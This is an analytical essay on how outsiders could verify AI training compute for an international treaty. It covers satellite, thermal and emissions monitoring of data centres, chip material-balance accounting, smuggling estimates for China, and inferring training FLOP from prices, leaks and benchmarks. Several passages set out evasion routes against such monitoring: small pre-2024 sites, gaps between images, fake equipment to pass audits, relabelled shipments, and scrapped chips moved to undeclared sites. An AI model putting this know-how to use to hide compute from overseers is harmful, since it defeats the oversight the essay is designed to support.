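Forecasts have been less reliable than measurements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that New Albany would pass 1 GW of total facility power in May 2026. That month, the site had 368 MW of IT power, or at most about 515 MW with cooling and other overheads. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, an early article on the database, said the site was using 691 MW, but Epoch AI's revised timeline doesn't reach that level at any date the article could have meant. The database's summary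 page currently lists 676 MW for New Albany, which is the November projection rather than a reading from a new image. Anyone using such data to judge compliance would need to separate observations from projections.

### How much of the world's computing the public data cover

When Epoch AI opened its database in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with the computing power of about 2.5 million H100 chips, or about 15 percent of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts that share at 44 percent, across 86 sites, by 16 September 2026. By 3 December the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI now lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power.

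The share of the world's AI computing power on Epoch AI's list has tripled in 13 months, which is impressive for a small group using public material. But the uncertainty interval is very wide. Epoch AI calculates the share by dividing by the world's total stock of chips, which is itself estimated from sales data. Even at the top of the interval, the list would miss about a fifth of the world's AI computing power.

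The kinds of sites missing from Epoch AI's database matter more than the percentage it covers. Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and warns that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power. A 10^26 FLOP training run would need roughly 20 to 42 MW, so it would fit comfortably into the kind of site the database is most likely to lack. A small site that opened before 2024 and now holds new chips could be left out for both reasons.

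The 46 percent figure shows how much researchers can find when owners make little effort to hide. Most companies on the list announced their projects, applied for permits and spoke to reporters. A covert project would presumably try much harder to avoid notice, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of finding a secret site. Epoch AI came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Prometheus, which is the best evidence of accidental discovery, but those sites were in a business park already known for data centres.

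An older dataset shows how much coverage depends on what owners disclose. Epoch AI's list of GPU clusters draws mainly on company statements and news reports. According to the website *US vs China*, it covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance in 2025, with 850,000 H100 equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China as of March that year. Part of this roughly eightfold gap is real, but part may exist only because Chinese owners publish less.

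The newer database also consists mostly of American sites, though Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to balance it. A coverage rate for China is hard to calculate because the country's total compute is so uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese users have access to about 2.8 million H100e, including chips they rent abroad, with confidence only to within a factor of ten. Horinger, one of the largest Huawei sites identified so far, would account for 3 percent of that total. If all the chips were in China, monitors would have to find about 35 sites of that size to account for them.

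Satellite images can still reveal large Chinese projects. Al Jazeera's open-source unit used them to follow a campus that the company Envision is developing at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. According to Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*, an Arabic summary of the investigation, the site went from farmland and a small village in July 2025 to a working first phase of about 200 MW in some 15 months. Envision advertises room for up to a million AI processors on the campus. Images worked well there, but the owner was also happy to talk about the project.

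### Heat, exhaust gases and electricity records

Ordinary photographs show construction better than use, since a finished building changes little from one month to the next. They do show a few signs of activity. Satellites often record each colour at a slightly different moment, so spinning fan blades leave coloured smears in the picture. Epoch AI used these smears, parked cars and water vapour above the cooling towers to judge which buildings at Horinger were running.

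Thermal images are a more direct test. Scher and Thiergart, who rate satellite infrared as highly feasible, suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips and their cooling run constantly. The New Albany video shows how informative heat can be, but it was filmed by a drone, and a foreign monitor could not fly one over another state's data centre without permission. The sharpest commercial thermal satellite that the Federation of American Scientists mentions is HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, with pixels of 3.5 metres. Its images can't pick out single fans, but they are probably sharp enough to tell a warm hall from a cold one.

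Gas-fired sites also emit nitrogen oxides. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports that NASA's TEMPO instrument measured the emissions from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2. TEMPO takes readings every hour, so it could in principle track changes in output during the day. But each of its pixels covers 2 by 4.5 km, and Colossus 2 is an extreme case, with nearly 1 GW of computing equipment and a dedicated gas plant. A data centre on the public grid produces no such plume, and TEMPO's hourly coverage includes the contiguous United States but not China.

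| Source | Pixel size | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, free | 10 m | Cleared land, new buildings and roofs |
| Commercial photographs | 50 cm | Data halls, generators and substations |
| Sharpest commercial and aerial photographs | 30 cm or less | Individual fans on cooling units |
| HotSat-2, thermal | 3.5 m | Probably which halls are giving off heat |
| TEMPO, air pollution | 2 × 4.5 km | Exhaust from a very large gas plant |

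The frequency of images can matter as much as their sharpness. Sentinel-2 passes frequently, but good commercial images cost hundreds to thousands of dollars each, and cloud can spoil them. Epoch AI's page on Horinger has seven high-resolution images, and its page on New Albany has six. In 2026 its dated observations of New Albany were 53, 67 and 105 days apart. A building could open during the 105-day gap and host a complete 90-day training run before the next observation. Construction usually takes a year or more and is harder to miss, although xAI reportedly built the first Colossus in 122 days. Scher and Thiergart's temperature test would need several thermal images of the same building in one day.

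Electricity records are unaffected by cloud cover or image resolution. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out, in a comparison of verification methods, that a data centre disguised as an ordinary building still draws an unusual amount of power. It estimates that 10,000 H100e draw about 10 MW, and a utility would certainly notice a customer of that size. But many other customers use similar amounts of power. The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount because it misses Chinese sites and many that companies run for their own use.

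The number of candidate sites grows quickly at lower loads. There are perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores and telephone exchanges also draw power around the clock. A 10^24 FLOP run, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, would need only about 0.4 MW on H100s, so searching for large electricity bills would not find it.

Access to electricity records is probably the bigger obstacle. A government can ask its own utilities for records, but another state's utilities have no reason to share them unless a treaty requires it. Grid figures may also understate how much electricity a site uses, because companies can generate their own power. The tents at New Albany run on dedicated gas plants, and the Ulanqab campus relies on 420 MW of wind farms with batteries. Electricity records are therefore most useful for checking a site that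 already looks suspicious, in a country that has agreed to share them.

### When the purpose of a building stays unclear

Even a sharp image of a known site may not reveal what the site is for. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. This may be a little too pessimistic, since Epoch AI noticed that two of the three zones at Horinger had the heavy cooling typical of AI and the third did not. But that comparison worked because Epoch AI already knew that Huawei was building a data centre there.

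Military sites are much harder to interpret. Republic World's *'Never Seen Anything Like It'*, a Reuters report, describes a huge complex in the deserts of western China, near the silos that hold the country's longest-range missiles. Satellite images show more than 80 concrete pads, armoured bunkers, airfields, railheads and two octagonal compounds with housing and large vehicles. Three analysts who studied the images thought the pads might be for mobile missile launchers or air defences, and that other buildings might serve electronic warfare, satellite communications or command. They could describe the structures with some confidence, but they inferred their purpose, partly from how close the missiles are. China's defence ministry did not answer questions.

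The compounds were built over six years, but nobody had publicly reported the scale of the construction before. A military base also has reasons unrelated to AI training for guards, bunkers, generators and its own power supply. If a state put 10,000 AI chips in a hall on such a base, an image might show a row of chillers beside the hall, but these could be cooling either a training cluster or a command centre's computers. To tell which, an analyst would need evidence from inside the base, such as a delivery record for the chips or an account from someone who had worked there.

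## Counting AI chips from factory to user

Monitors would need luck to find a delivery record for a particular hall on a military base, but they can also start from the factory and trace where all the chips went. A covert project needs chips whatever building it uses, so any chips that monitors can't trace might belong to one.

### The material balance

The calculation is a subtraction:

unaccounted stock = chips made − chips retired − chips located

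Retired chips have failed or been scrapped. Located chips are those that monitors have traced to a known site and user. All other chips are unaccounted for, though not necessarily hidden.

According to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports, unaccounted for. They may have gone to China, but they could also be in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between zero and 50,000 chips were diverted to China.

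Each term in the global balance is an estimate with its own error. If the errors are independent, the error in the result is the square root of the sum of their squares. The figures below are invented, except for the total, which is close to the real total for the end of 2025.

| Term | H100e | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 20.0 million | ± 2.0 million |
| Retired | 0.4 million | ± 0.2 million |
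| Located | 18.6 million | ± 0.9 million |
| Unaccounted for | 1.0 million | ± 2.2 million |

Even though monitors in this example have accounted for 95 percent of all chips, they know only that the unaccounted stock is probably between zero and 3.2 million H100e. Nearly all of the error comes from the production figure, so counting every located chip perfectly would still leave an error of 2.0 million. The square-root rule understates the total error if the individual errors share a cause. If analysts assume too low a price for every Nvidia chip, for example, they will overestimate production in every quarter, and adding up more quarters won't average the mistake away.

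Even a small percentage of the world's stock of AI chips is a lot of computing power. One percent of 20 million H100e is 200,000. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s, or 0.16 percent of the stock, so 200,000 could do six such runs at once.

### The missing plutonium at Tokai

Nuclear inspectors have struggled with this arithmetic for decades. They take the amount of nuclear material in a plant at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes or ends up in the waste.

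In January 2003 Japanese officials disclosed that the Tokai plant, which had been extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel since 1977, had produced 206 kg less than it should have. This was about 3 percent of the total. But the IAEA assumes that 8 kg may be enough for a bomb, so the discrepancy was equivalent to about 25 bombs. A review later attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to residue on the fuel's metal casing and 29 kg to radioactive decay. The remaining 59 kg was less than 1 percent of the plant's output, but still enough for seven bombs on the same assumption. Nobody showed that any of it had been stolen, but the accounts alone were not enough to rule out theft.

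Chips should be easier to track than plutonium dissolved in acid, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. At an ordinary nuclear power station, inspectors count whole fuel assemblies, and the difference between the count and the records should be exactly zero. A register of every AI chip could work the same way. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes two steps in this direction. Companies would notify the American government when a controlled chip was exported or changed owner, and software would let an owner prove that a chip was not in China. Without such a register, outsiders have to estimate the number of chips from what customers paid for them.

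### How many chips exist

Epoch AI estimates that more than half of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were sold that year. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade-press report on newer Epoch AI work, states that the combined peak 8-bit computing power of all chips sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI's sales figures imply a total of about 12 million H100e in mid-2025, which would grow to about 31 million by mid-2026. One percent of that is 310,000 H100e, enough for nearly ten training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

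For Nvidia, whose chips make up over 60 percent of the total, Epoch AI starts with the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing. It splits that revenue among chip models based on what executives tell investors, then divides each share by the model's estimated average price. The H100 and the closely related H200 cost between $22,000 and $35,000, depending on the year and the buyer.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed figures in October 2025 that can be used to check this method. Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation, called Hopper, and 3 million of the next, Blackwell, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Errors of 8 and 15 percent are good for an outside estimate, and they partly cancel in the total. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells because Nvidia counted the two halves of each chip separately, so an analyst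 who missed this would have doubled the Blackwell count.

The method can fail badly when a company discloses less, as it did with Amazon's chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated, largely from the size of two data centres, that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. In a note in its data table that month, it said it was relatively confident that shipments exceeded 2 million. About a week later, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. Although Amazon wasn't hiding anything, the estimate was too high by 1.1 million chips of a single model, equivalent to roughly 730,000 H100e, or 23 runs of 10^26 FLOP.

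Epoch AI warns that most of the 90 percent intervals in *AI Chip Sales*, its public database of these estimates, span about a factor of two. Those intervals mostly apply to one chip in one quarter, and the world total should be more accurate because some of the errors offset each other. The database also leaves out several smaller product lines, such as Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, which Epoch AI thinks probably add less than 10 percent to the world's computing power. Leaving them out is reasonable for a study of industry trends, but 10 percent of 20 million H100e would be 2 million H100e.

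### Old chips and chips in transit

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips. Sales have grown so fast that older chips hardly affect the total. Epoch's quarterly sales table lists only about 1.6 million H100e for 2022 and 2023 combined, or 8 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. A treaty would still have to account for these chips, because they are enough for 50 training runs. Companies will replace them with newer ones, and a state could report the old chips as scrap while moving them to an undeclared site. Monitors would have to see the chips destroyed before they could safely subtract them.

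Many chips are also somewhere between the factory and a working data centre. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and installation can take months more. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running by then, with the rest in warehouses, on lorries or waiting for power. Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory that the sales figures don't include, according to Epoch AI.

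This makes the date of the count important. Cumulative sales rose from about 16 million to 20 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, or more than 40,000 a day, and one day's sales were more than enough for a 10^26 run. If the data centre counted its chips a day after the factory closed its books, the balance could be off by enough chips for a covert project.

Knowing who bought the chips only partly solves the problem. Five large companies (Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own around 60 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's chips, and Epoch AI can assign some of the rest to xAI, the cloud company CoreWeave and customers in China. It has no full breakdown for roughly a quarter, which belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies and government-backed projects, among others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also doesn't cover which country the chips are in or who rents them.

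Probably more than half of the world's AI computing power is at sites missing from Epoch AI's list of data centres, so public data leaves a very large stock of chips unaccounted for. Nearly all of these chips are presumably used for ordinary business.

### Customs, procurement and court records

Company accounts show how many chips a manufacturer sold. Researchers use records of specific shipments, buyers or suspects to find out where those chips went.

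**Customs data.** The research group C4ADS, which investigates illicit networks, searched trade records from Southeast Asia and elsewhere. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The search could find only goods that the paperwork identified as Nvidia chips, and smugglers have labelled chips as tea or toys, according to CNAS.

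**Procurement notices.** Chinese universities and research institutes publish notices for many of their purchases. C4ADS found that they had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of much larger contracts. Private companies don't have to publish such notices, and sensitive state buyers can have their names removed. The Wire China, which used similar records to study Nvidia's Chinese partners, says that a notice shows who won a contract but not whether the goods arrived.

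Criminal cases contain the best evidence on quantities of smuggled chips, because prosecutors can obtain emails, invoices and witnesses. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), a company in Southeast Asia had ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers at their direction, and at least $510 million worth went to China. But an indictment is an allegation, it can come long after the shipments, and it covers only people who were caught.

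The Supermicro case also suggests that the "located" term can be too high. The FBI alleges that the defendants set up fake equipment to pass audits. An inspector who counted that equipment would have recorded chips as located when they were already in China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes other prosecutions involving relabelled goods and companies that looked legitimate.

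Some transfers leave little trace in these records because the first sale takes place inside the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Nvidia's accounts would show an American customer for these chips.

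The trade and procurement records show routes better than quantities. If the chips in the 50 shipments cost about $30,000 each, like those the universities bought, C4ADS found roughly 500 chips in total. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. It also used company records to study who owns Megaspeed, and found possible ties to China. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, so this one lead matters far more to a count than dozens of small shipments.

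### How many chips smugglers took to China

Smuggling is the closest thing to a real test of chip accounting, because buyers and sellers are trying to hide. The most detailed public estimate, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, is that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with 90 percent confidence and a median of 660,000. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's computing power. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

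Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 H100e. The Supermicro case, with about 141,000, and the Megaspeed case, with about 111,000, make up nine-tenths of the documented total. The Megaspeed chips, however, may simply be somewhere else.

Epoch AI gets from these cases to a total by two routes. The first follows chips out of the legal supply chain:

1. Reduce each case for doubt about its size. Supermicro counts for between half and all of the $2.5 billion, and Megaspeed for between none and all of the missing chips. Taking the middle of both ranges brings the documented total down to about 190,000 H100e.
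2. Reduce the total again for false or exaggerated reports. Epoch AI assumes that about 80 percent of what is reported is accurate, which leaves roughly 150,000.
3. Divide by the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25 percent, which gives roughly 610,000.

Epoch AI's simulation repeats this kind of calculation many times with different values for each input. Its median is about 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

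The smuggling estimate depends most on the detection rate in the last step, which is also its least well-supported input. Epoch AI based the central value partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60. If credible cases total 150,000 H100e, a 10 percent detection rate implies that 1.5 million were smuggled, and an 80 percent rate implies 190,000. These figures are close to the ends of the simulation's range, so most of the uncertainty about smuggling comes from the detection rate.

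The other method is to count sales inside China, where reselling these chips is legal and dealers advertise openly. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. Newspapers found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that most sold between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds about a fifth for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

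Epoch AI averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the first. Their rough agreement is reassuring, but the combined range is probably too narrow. Its lower end, 290,000, is higher than that of either estimate because of the averaging, not because of new evidence. Some of the same chips are also probably counted in both estimates, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips to China during 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model has two kinds of smuggler: shell companies that buy small batches from resellers, and genuine cloud companies that buy large orders and pass some of them on. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Together, the sellers claimed to have around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls these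 data patchy, and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips.

The table gives the figures by year as Epoch AI compares them, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Year and source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
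| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The estimates differ more in H100e than in chips because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer models. It assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are much faster than H100s. Two monitors could therefore agree on how many chips are missing and still disagree by half about the missing computing power.

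The three studies agree, but two of them draw on the third. ChinaTalk projected CNAS's figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch AI based its resale model partly on CNAS's. If CNAS misjudged the typical dealer, the other two studies may contain the same error.

### Chips made in China

Imported chips are easier to trace from outside China than domestic ones, because they come from a foreign seller with published accounts, cross a border and may be sold or exported in breach of a law that foreign prosecutors enforce. A chip that Huawei designs, a Chinese factory makes and a Chinese data centre installs may not appear in any record outside China.

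Estimates of Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips in 2025 differ by up to a factor of four. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 chips, the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, and the US Commerce Department only 200,000. Epoch AI uses 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis gave more detail. It suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Epoch AI's figure is equivalent to about 530,000 H100e. The Commerce Department's would be at most around 150,000 H100e, which assumes that every chip was the faster of Huawei's two main models. The difference is enough for about a dozen training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

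Epoch AI gives a 90 percent range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e for that year, which looks far too narrow given that estimates of the number of chips differ by a factor of four. In its data table, Epoch AI describes its ranges for Huawei's unit counts as "relatively unprincipled" because they aren't based on a revenue model. The chips' speed is also uncertain, with published figures for the older Ascend 910B differing by more than 40 percent.

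Chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, are much easier to count because the company is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange. Its annual report for 2025 gives 127,673 chips made and 117,436 sold. Excluding cheap chips for small devices, Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip, or roughly 29,000 H100e. This precision depends on Cambricon continuing to publish the numbers, and the Chinese government could presumably stop it from doing so.

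Companies with a stake in export rules also make claims about China's chip output. In July 2026, a Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China had "millions of domestic chips", more than its military could need. Epoch AI's figures suggest about 1.4 million from Huawei and Cambricon by the end of 2025, so "millions" may well have been accurate by July 2026. But Nvidia wants permission to sell more chips to China, and large domestic production would weaken the case for restricting those sales.

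Analysts can check a count of chips by estimating how much computing a country needs. In ChinaTalk's estimate, China's AI services and training would require the equivalent of about 560,000 H100 chips working at once. The author assumes that 20 percent of all chips are working at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million, almost the same as ChinaTalk's separate count of the supply. But the author considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. The calculation would also miss a secret training project, because it starts from the uses of AI that outsiders know about.

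Import records for parts can also reduce the uncertainty. Until recently, Huawei depended on foreign suppliers for high-speed memory and on TSMC in Taiwan for the processors inside many Ascend chips. Each chip needs a known amount of both, so the records give an upper limit on how many chips Huawei could finish. This limit becomes less useful as Chinese factories make more of these parts.

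## What publications, products and benchmark trends show about training runs

Analysts can estimate how many FLOP a training run took from the developer's papers, the models it sells access to and the test scores it announces. The accuracy of these estimates depends mostly on how much the developer has chosen to publish. They complement chip counts, since even a perfect count would not reveal what the owners had done with the chips.

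### Estimates from size and data

The most accurate estimates come from the number of parameters and tokens, as with Llama 3.1, but they depend on the developer publishing both.

The big AI companies now usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Anyone can count the parameters of a model they can download, but the files don't show how much text the company used to train it. With other models, outsiders have to guess the size as well. Price is one clue, because larger models cost more to run. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* lists Anthropic's prices per million output tokens as $75 for Claude 3 Opus, $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These prices probably rank the three models correctly by size, but they include a profit margin,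 so Opus isn't necessarily five times as large as Sonnet.

The amount of data is even harder to guess. In 2022, DeepMind researchers worked out which mix of model size and data should produce the best model for a given amount of compute, and used it to train a model called Chinchilla. Companies now train smaller models on more data than this mix calls for, because smaller models are cheaper to run. According to Dwarkesh, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the most advanced models may go as much as 100 times past the Chinchilla optimum. An analyst who guessed a model's size correctly but assumed the optimal amount of data could therefore underestimate its compute by a factor of up to 100.

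Public estimates may also leave out computing that a treaty would count. Epoch AI includes pre-training and post-training but not the computing used to produce artificial training data, although European rules count some of that computing. For Microsoft's small model phi-4, producing this data took about 25 percent of the pre-training budget, which Epoch AI calls an extreme case. Developers also spend computing on reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI notes that existing rules leave these out entirely.

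### Estimates from chips, time and money

Outsiders can sometimes get the numbers for the hardware-based formula from a leak. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100. At between 20 and 60 percent utilisation, the run would have taken between 1.4 × 10^25 and 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The top of that range is three times the bottom, even with leaked figures for both chip count and training time.

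Without a leak, outsiders usually start by estimating how many chips a developer has in total. This works well for ruling out training runs that would need too many of those chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a 10^27 FLOP run would need at least 200,000 of them for about three months. Josh You thought it would be irresponsible for OpenAI to commit that many chips to one run when it also needed them for customers and experiments.

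A developer's total stock of compute is a poor basis for estimating the size of a run that did happen. A 10^26 FLOP run would have taken less than 2 percent of OpenAI's stock a year later, and You's hypothetical run would have taken at least 40 percent, so the share that goes to one run can vary twentyfold. The stock is also uncertain. Epoch AI describes its estimates of developers' total compute as more tentative than its usual data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used this approach to estimate the training compute of Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model of early 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the Mythos* quotes the figure of around 10^27 FLOP, which Greenblatt called speculation.

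Outsiders can make similar estimates from spending if a company discloses what a run cost and they know the price of chip time. Papers and job adverts are more useful for learning about plans. A company that advertises for engineers to keep 50,000 chips working together probably expects to have that many, but the advert won't give the date or size of a run. It would be hard to put a margin of error on an estimate based on such an advert.

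Financial filings can be more informative because false statements in them carry legal risk. Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 share prospectus that it had delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for the original date and the delay.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for AI models. If researchers train a series of models in the same way with increasing amounts of compute, the scores tend to rise along a smooth curve. An analyst could then use the curve to estimate a new model's compute from its score. This only works if its developer used similar methods.

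Estimating training compute from benchmark scores can fail badly, as it would have with OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI believes that o1 was GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning, which probably took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI thinks that the same amount of extra pre-training would have barely changed the scores. An analyst using a curve from older models would have inferred a far larger training run than OpenAI needed.

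Scores also stop rising when a test becomes too easy. Understanding AI reports scores of 86.4 percent for GPT-4, 88.7 for GPT-4o and 90.2 for GPT-4.1 on MMLU, a general knowledge test. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that gives correct answers can't score much above 93 percent. With so little room left, a model trained with far more compute might score only a point or two higher.

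Newer benchmarks fix that problem, but algorithmic progress affects all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that improvements in training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. MIRI's draft treaty uses a threefold rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers tenfold or more possible, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. But Dwarkesh reports small-scale experiments in which better data gave a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025 and better models a 3.7-fold gain, which is less than twofold a year if the two multiply.

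Analysts who apply a two-year-old curve to a new model will overestimate its compute ninefold if the true rate of improvement is threefold a year, and 36-fold if it is sixfold. They could correct for this if they knew the rate, but it probably also differs between companies. At the sixfold rate, a developer that is secretly a year ahead in its methods will appear to have used six times as much compute as it did.

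The table compares the methods. The errors are rough, and the second row covers only uncertainty about utilisation.

| What outsiders know | Likely error in the compute estimate |
|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens, both published | Factor of 2 |
| Number of chips and length of run | Factor of 1.7 |
| Approximate size only | Up to a factor of 100 |
| The developer's total stock of chips | Factor of 10 or more |
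| Benchmark scores | Factor of 6 for each year the developer is ahead or behind |

### A check against Anthropic's figures

Developers rarely release figures that could test these estimates. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) allows a partial test because it puts most of that year's Claude models below 10^26 FLOP. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote the same day that people often overestimate the compute needed to train the company's models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026).

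Kaplan's statement gives no figures for individual models, so it shows the direction of the error better than its size. An outsider who had put a typical Claude model at 3 × 10^26 FLOP would now know the estimate was at least three times too high. Greenblatt's 10^27 for Mythos would be at least ten times too high if Mythos were one of the models below 10^26, but it may not be. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the word "most" means Mythos and its sister model Fable could have used more than 10^26, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 as well. Nesov thinks several earlier Opus models were below it.

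An older case gives a better idea of the size of the error. In early 2025 Anthropic told an article's author that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (reproduced in Willison, 2025). If this means $20 million to $50 million, and an hour on an H100 cost $2 to $4, the money would buy 5 to 25 million chip-hours. At 40 percent utilisation, those would do 7 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so 10^26 would be 3 to 14 times too high.

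These overestimates are what one would expect when training methods improve faster than outsiders realise. For a monitor, overestimates mean false alarms, but lowering every estimate to correct for this would be risky, because a less efficient developer might have used as much compute as outsiders thought.

McCandlish also concluded that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss some very capable models. Anthropic had supported a Californian law with that threshold, but for this reason it has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. The company expects the change to affect it more than most other developers. It has also started to publish how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If other companies did the same, outsiders could make much better estimates from a developer's total stock of chips.

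### Progress that compute does not explain

When AI models suddenly improve faster, larger training runs are a plausible explanation. After the release of Mythos, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the jump.

Anthropic gave scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and about 15 staff interviews to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of benchmarks, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, according to findings quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It thought that most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's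 use of AI in its own research. Compute was presumably still contributing to progress, and METR's conclusion about the general pace does not show how large the Mythos run was.

An outsider with only the scores could have badly misjudged how much compute was used. Suppose that compute had been growing fivefold a year and training methods had been improving sixfold. A normal year of progress would then be equivalent to a 30-fold increase in compute, and 1.9 years of progress in one year would be equivalent to about a 640-fold increase. An analyst who assumed that methods were still improving sixfold would attribute the remaining factor of 107 to compute. If compute had in fact kept growing fivefold, the analyst would overestimate the compute used in the latest run by a factor of about 21.

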